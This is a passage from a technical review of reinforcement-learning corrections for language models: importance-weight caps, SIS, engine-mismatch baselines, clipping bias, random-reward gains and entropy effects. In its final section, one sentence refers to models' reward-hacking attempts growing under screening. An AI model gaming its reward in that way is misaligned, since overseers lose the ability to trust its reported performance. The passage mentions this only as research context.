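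The ablations give clearer evidence about where a cap should act. In the smallest model, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced the weights of about as many tokens as CIS did, but accuracy fell to 8.9%. CIS reduces the weights of many high-probability tokens by small amounts, whereas a tight fixed cap mostly affects rare tokens. Accuracy also dropped, to 6.0%, when Yu and colleagues added a lower limit to CIS that raised small weights. The untrained model scored 28.9%. Weights below 1 contributed only 0.04% of the variance, so the lower limit added bias while barely reducing variance.

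### Masking whole responses

A token mask leaves the rest of the response in the batch. A whole-response mask drops the entire response if the product of its token weights is too large or too small, which also addresses prefixes that the learner would rarely reach. But the product depends heavily on length. In an example from the verl documentation, an average token ratio of 1.1 gives a weight of 2.6 for a response of ten tokens and about 13,780 for one of a hundred. A fixed threshold therefore acts as another length filter, because it keeps the short response and discards the long one even though their tokens match equally well.

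Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios solves this problem, since both responses then score 1.1. A typical allowed range is 0.999 to 1.001. But the average can hide a large mismatch at a single token. If a response of 10,000 tokens contains one token with a ratio of 0.0001 and all the others match exactly, its geometric mean is 0.9991 and it stays in the batch. The learner then trains on thousands of tokens that follow one it would almost never generate.

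### Accepting some tokens as on-policy

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts rejection sampling, a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. Its method, selective importance sampling (SIS), accepts each drawn token with probability w/M, where M is the largest ratio p/q among the possible next tokens. Accepted tokens follow the learner's distribution exactly, so SIS gives them a weight of 1. Rejected tokens keep their weight w.

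Li and colleagues state that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it does not. Accepted tokens are a correct sample on their own, and a system that kept only those would need no weights. The rejected tokens are what the test left behind, so they no longer follow q, and the ratio p/q is the wrong weight for them. On average, SIS gives a token the weight

w + (w/M)(1 − w)

instead of w. The error is largest for the token with the largest ratio, which always passes the test and always gets a weight of 1. In the three-answer example, this is C. Its update is +0.008, about half of what it gets with no correction. Keeping only accepted answers would give an unbiased update but use 22% of the batch.

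SIS nevertheless improved results in practice. In an eight-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.6% with GRPO and from 51.2% to 55.1% with DAPO. Both methods also did better with SIS than without it when the learner made 16 updates per batch. Lower variance, which results from the test bringing the largest weights down to 1, is a more likely explanation than accepted tokens having a ratio of 1 and so avoiding clipping. SIS also helped when neither run used clipping, raising accuracy from 48.1% to 51.8%. SIS is best understood as a random cap, and its results support trading some bias for stability but do not show that it makes old data on-policy.

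### A comparison without mismatch

A correction is hard to judge without knowing how training would have gone if the generation and training software had matched. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides this baseline with VeXact, a generation program that computes exactly the same token probabilities as the training software. VeXact does this by using the same model code and fixing the order of every calculation, which makes it slower.

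A 30-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE, one update per batch and ordinary vLLM generation began to decline after 280 updates, and its average reward on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same setup reached 0.534. Only the generation software differed, so engine mismatch alone can ruin a training run.

The researchers then tested clipping in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, making four updates per batch. Training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. The usual KL estimates looked normal during the first decline because they compared the learner with p_old, and the error was between p_old and the sampler.

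Passing the sampler's probabilities to the clipping rule prevented the final collapse, but reward still fell to about 0.4. Although this corrected the ratio, the training software still computed the gradient. In a separate check over ten updates, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

Of the corrections tested, the one that matched VeXact most closely added two steps to clipping. It multiplied each token's clipped loss by a capped weight p_old/q, as in the verl formula, and discarded whole responses whose accumulated engine error was too large. Measuring that error with p_old/q worked better than using p/q. The ratio p/q also counts the learner's own movement, which clipping already limits.

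This is the strongest evidence that ordinary corrections can control engine mismatch, because the baseline shows what they should achieve. But it comes from one small model on mathematics problems, and without a baseline like VeXact, a developer can't directly check whether the thresholds are right. Discarded responses may also have contained useful information.

### Which correction addresses which bias?

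The table compares each correction with doing nothing, taking the learner's expected reward at temperature 1 as the target. "Drift" means the pull toward or away from the sampler, and "untouched" includes changes too small to matter. Where an entry gives two outcomes, the result depends on whether the threshold removes tokens the learner needs. No correction in the table can give credit to a token the sampler never draws or restore responses a filter has discarded. Only the whole-response methods change the mix of prefixes.

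| Correction | Drift when every token is possible | Drift from a shortened token list | Too little credit for rare tokens | Wrong mix of prefixes | Earlier filtering of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with recomputed probabilities | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Exact token weights | removed | untouched | removed | untouched | untouched |
| Capped token weights, including CIS | reduced | untouched | reduced | untouched | untouched |
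| Masked token weights | reduced or worsened | untouched | reduced or worsened | untouched | untouched |
| Selective acceptance (SIS) | reduced | untouched | reduced or worsened | untouched | untouched |
| Exact whole-response weights | removed | untouched | removed | removed | untouched |
| Whole-response masks | reduced | untouched | reduced or worsened | reduced | worsened if long responses go first |
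| Score centering | removed | removed | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Score centering with capped weights | removed | removed | reduced | untouched | untouched |
| Sampler Replay | removed | removed | untouched | untouched | untouched |

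## Does clipping favour what the model already tends to do?

PPO's clipping limits how far the learner moves on one batch, but it may also bias the learner towards tokens that were already likely. Its bounds apply to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so an unlikely token has less room to rise in absolute terms. With the usual bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, if a token starts at a probability of 0.02, rewards stop raising it once it reaches 0.024. A token that starts at 0.9 can never reach the upper bound, because its probability would have to be 1.08.

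| Sampler's probability | Rewards stop raising it at | Rise in logit needed | Penalties stop lowering it at | Fall in logit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.016 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | never | – | 0.72 | 1.25 |

The upper bound therefore restricts probability increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. The lower bound partly offsets this, because it stops penalising rare tokens after a smaller drop in probability than common ones. A single large update can overshoot either bound.

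The two effects do not cancel, even when the rewards are random. Suppose the next token is either a common one, with probability 0.98, or a rare one, with probability 0.02. A coin toss gives each response an advantage of +1 or −1, and the system makes two updates per batch, each on half of the responses. If the first update happens to raise the rare token's probability to 0.03, a ratio of 1.5, clipping in the second update removes the gradient from the rare token's samples with advantage +1 but keeps it for those with −1. The average update to the token's logit is then 0.02 × ½ × (−1.5) × 0.97 = −0.015. If the first update instead lowers the probability by the same factor, to 0.013, clipping removes the gradient from the samples with advantage −1, and the average update is only +0.007. Both averages would be zero without clipping. If the two cases are equally likely, clipping lowers the rare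 token's logit on average.

### Gains from random rewards

This kind of bias became the explanation for a surprising result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, with rewards decided by coin toss. After 300 steps, its accuracy on the 500-problem MATH-500 benchmark had risen by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

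Even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, that alone does not explain why random rewards work. GRPO centers the rewards, so most of the penalized answers would be correct too.

Much of the gain came from the model writing code more often. Before training, it wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code, and it was right in 61% of those responses and 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 96%. Making the untrained model start every response by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping had amplified the model's habit of writing code because that habit was already common.

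They tested this by removing clipping in three ways. One removed it in the code, and the other two changed batch sizes so that each batch had a single update. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the rise in accuracy and code use. But unclipped runs with other random seeds varied widely, and some improved by chance. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute such gains to clipping bias and warn that they do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

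### Gains without clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with similar settings and saw the opposite pattern. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

They also calculate that, for a single response, the unclipped part of the objective is typically at least 17 times as large as the change from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages out over many responses, while a consistent bias does not. If the clipping term always had the same direction, its average could be as large as the remaining noise after about 290 responses (17²). The training runs are better evidence, since they show that a model can improve under random rewards without clipping.

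The gains also extended beyond Qwen's mathematics models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training without clipping, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because these rewards misplace less of their credit. They calculate that, in a group with c correct answers out of G, replacing correct rewards with random ones reduces the credit for correct answers by c(G − c)/G on average. Correct rewards would have given those answers exactly that much credit, so random rewards leave them with an average of zero, whether the model is strong or weak. The variance of this loss shrinks as c rises above half of G, which may explain why stronger models fluctuate less, but not why they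 improve.

### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to study the model instead of the algorithm. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its development on generated arithmetic problems, each for 500 updates with a group size of four.

Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, a later stage with more selective, task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

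Four of the eight runs produced most of that last gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points for only three. A random walk could produce such a spread. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain far more, so a few lucky runs can raise the average even if training doesn't consistently favour correct answers.

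Mao and colleagues prove that with random rewards and exact sampling, the unclipped gradient has zero mean but nonzero covariance. The covariance is proportional to the average of the score (the gradient of a response's log-probability) multiplied by its own transpose, so the random steps are largest in directions where the score varies most across the model's responses. The starting model and the prompts therefore influence how the model changes, even though the rewards are random.

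Clipping is not necessary for these gains. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no token's ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2, yet some runs with random rewards still improved. In the later experiments, only 0.24% of updates contained a token whose ratio left that range. Two non-random factors also affected the later updates. The sampler used top-p 0.95, and an extra loss term acted like a constant advantage of −0.01 on every token, which by the sign law pushes entropy slightly upward.

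Another experiment trained two versions of the model on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

| Source of the responses | Learner from the end of pretraining | Learner from mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Mid-training | +2.9 | +13.7 |

Within each row, both learners received the same correct and incorrect answers, so the quality of the batch cannot explain their difference. The input also mattered. When random tokens replaced the questions but the instruction to solve a math problem remained, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

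Memorized benchmark answers are a rival explanation for the gains from random rewards. Mao and colleagues report that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which tested random and inverted rewards, found signs that Qwen2.5 had seen benchmark problems before, and no lasting gain from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes a switch from reasoning to memorized answers to specific layers. OLMo-2's gains on generated problems show that memorized answers are not the whole explanation, although its mid-training text included similar arithmetic.

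The choice of prompts also changes the result. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B when all the prompts are mathematical, while training on a broad range of prompts tends to raise entropy and degrade a model. They reason that the model samples likely responses more often, so those responses receive random rewards more often. When rewards are centered, though, likely responses also receive random penalties more often, so this does not explain a consistent gain.

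Only a narrower version of the original claim is still supported. Random rewards can bring out a useful habit that a model already has, even without clipping, but the outcome varies greatly between runs.

### Clipping and entropy

The effect of clipping on entropy is better established. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the upper bound lowers entropy and the lower bound raises it when one token dominates after most prefixes. The dominant token's probability has little room to rise, so the upper bound mainly stops rare tokens from gaining probability, while the lower bound stops them from losing it.

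Language models usually meet this condition. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of prefixes before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A randomly initialised model gives next tokens nearly equal probabilities, and training it with clipping and random rewards left its entropy roughly constant.

To isolate the effect, Park and colleagues gave a three-billion-parameter model one ordinary update with correct rewards, then ran the next update from copies of the full training state, varying only the clipping. The lower bound raised entropy by 0.5 to 0.6 thousandths of a nat, and the upper bound lowered it by about 1.5 thousandths. With bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping therefore lowers entropy overall, as in the two-token example. Unlike the entropy drift from temperature or top-p sampling, this effect can occur without a mismatch at the start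 of a batch, as long as the batch is used for several updates.

Lower entropy does not explain the gains from random rewards. Park and colleagues found that random rewards with clipping lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but Shao and colleagues found gains mainly in Qwen. Chen and colleagues also saw both accuracy and entropy rise in unclipped runs.

With correct rewards, removing the upper clipping bound helped a seven-billion-parameter model find a wider range of solutions. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the model solved 58.5% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 53.5% with both bounds. Its average accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, at 38.2% compared with 38.0%. Removing only the lower bound reduced the share of problems solved within 32 attempts to 50.2% and single-attempt accuracy to 35.6%. Each figure averages three runs, and results on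 one benchmark varied widely between runs.

### Wider bounds and old samples

A less drastic remedy is to widen the upper bound. DAPO raises it from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets a token with probability 0.02 reach 0.0256 in one batch instead of 0.024. The difference compounds over batches. If every batch raised the token's probability exactly to its bound, reaching 0.5 would take 18 batches with the narrower bound and 14 with the wider one.

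Old samples make the asymmetry matter more, because more of their ratios lie outside the bounds. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that greater staleness increased clipping and made entropy fall faster. Most of the tokens with extreme ratios were improbable. As in the two-token example, when a token's ratio is above the upper bound, clipping removes updates that would raise its probability but keeps those that would lower it.

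Raising the upper bound improved accuracy and slowed the fall in entropy. Lowering the lower bound, which lets through more penalties on improbable tokens, reduced accuracy and made entropy fall faster. Penalties already outweighed rewards in these runs because failed responses were longer and, especially early in training, more common.

For each batch, BAPO raises both clipping bounds in small steps until tokens with positive advantages supply a chosen share of the loss, or until the bounds reach preset limits. Raising the upper bound admits more rewards for rare tokens, and raising the lower bound filters out more penalties. BAPO did better than both standard clipping and a fixed wider upper bound at several levels of staleness. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO reached 70.8% on AIME 2024. The target share is a design choice, and meeting it does not make the update an unbiased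 estimate of the policy gradient.

### What exact on-policy training does anyway

Training can concentrate on common answers even without clipping or mismatch. How a model divides its probability among correct answers does not affect expected reward, but it does affect the path of gradient ascent. In the three-answer example, the exact update already favors B over C.

Suppose training follows this exact gradient in very small steps, with no sampling error:

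| Stage | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| A has fallen to 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| A has fallen to 1% | 1% | 95% | 4% |

C's probability rises at first, then falls by more than it rose, although C always earns the full reward. The policy gradient produces this effect, so it is not bias relative to the policy gradient. The effect does depend on the form of the update, since a rule that raised the logits of B and C equally would keep their probabilities at a ratio of three to one.

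Because groups are finite, chance also affects which answers are reinforced. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that if one correct answer happens to appear three times in a group and another appears once, the first receives three times the reinforcement and becomes more likely to appear again. In a small simulated model that started with equal probabilities, GRPO settled on a single correct answer, and which one it was depended on chance.

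An answer becomes hard to recover once its probability falls well below one divided by the group size. At 4%, C appears in only 28% of groups of eight. Clay and colleagues saw a similar threshold when they rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after a delay of 40 steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did.

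GRPO gives correct answers more weight on prompts where the model rarely succeeds, which works against favouring what the model already tends to do. However, it does not give a rare correct answer more weight than a common one in the same group. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), clipping does not limit the extra weight, because it bounds the probability ratio and not the advantage, and lucky guesses receive the extra weight too.

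Lochab and colleagues instead add a penalty to the objective for uneven probabilities among correct answers. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to ten percentage points, while single-attempt accuracy stayed competitive. Removing sampling bias is therefore not enough to preserve several correct approaches in a model, and the objective also has to reward variety.

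### Telling clipping bias from ordinary concentration

Researchers could use random rewards to separate the two if they measured the probabilities of particular behaviors instead of accuracy. Suppose a model starts with one behavior at 90% and another at 10%. With exact sampling and no clipping, the average gradient is zero, so chance should move different runs in different directions. If the rarer behavior consistently fell in more runs with clipping than without it, clipping would be the likely cause. The unclipped runs are essential because large steps can shift a probability slightly even when they average zero.

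Such a test would need many seeds, because Mao and colleagues' results varied so widely that eight runs could easily give a misleading result. Copying the training state before changing the clipping, as Park and colleagues did, would remove much of this noise.

A second test could use correct rewards and two equally good behaviors that start at equal probabilities. With finite groups, one behavior should come to dominate, and which one should vary between runs. Larger groups should slow this drift, because the share of each behavior in the sample stays closer to its expected value. They would not remove clipping bias or the exact gradient's bias toward a behavior that starts out more common.

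### From mathematics to honesty and caution

None of these experiments measured honesty or caution. Clipping applies to any token, so if a model has a 2% chance of beginning a sentence with an admission of uncertainty, the upper bound will slow the growth of that opening even when it earns a reward. But a trait such as caution doesn't depend on a single token. A model can express doubt in many ways, each of them rare, and once it has written the first words of a caveat, the rest may be nearly certain. Clipping would then mainly affect whether the model starts a caveat.

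The direction of the effect would also vary, because the same asymmetry would help preserve caution where it is the usual response and hold it back where it is rare. The closest evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to write Python code more often, although the rewards had nothing to do with it. That is one habit in one model family, and clipping may not have caused it. The growth of hacking attempts under screening is not evidence for this mechanism, because those attempts had a real advantage in reward.

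A direct test would measure how often models admit uncertainty or decline risky requests on a fixed set of prompts, before and after training on mathematics with and without clipping. It would need to include models in which these behaviours start out common and models in which they start out rare, because the proposed bias would shift the two groups in opposite directions.
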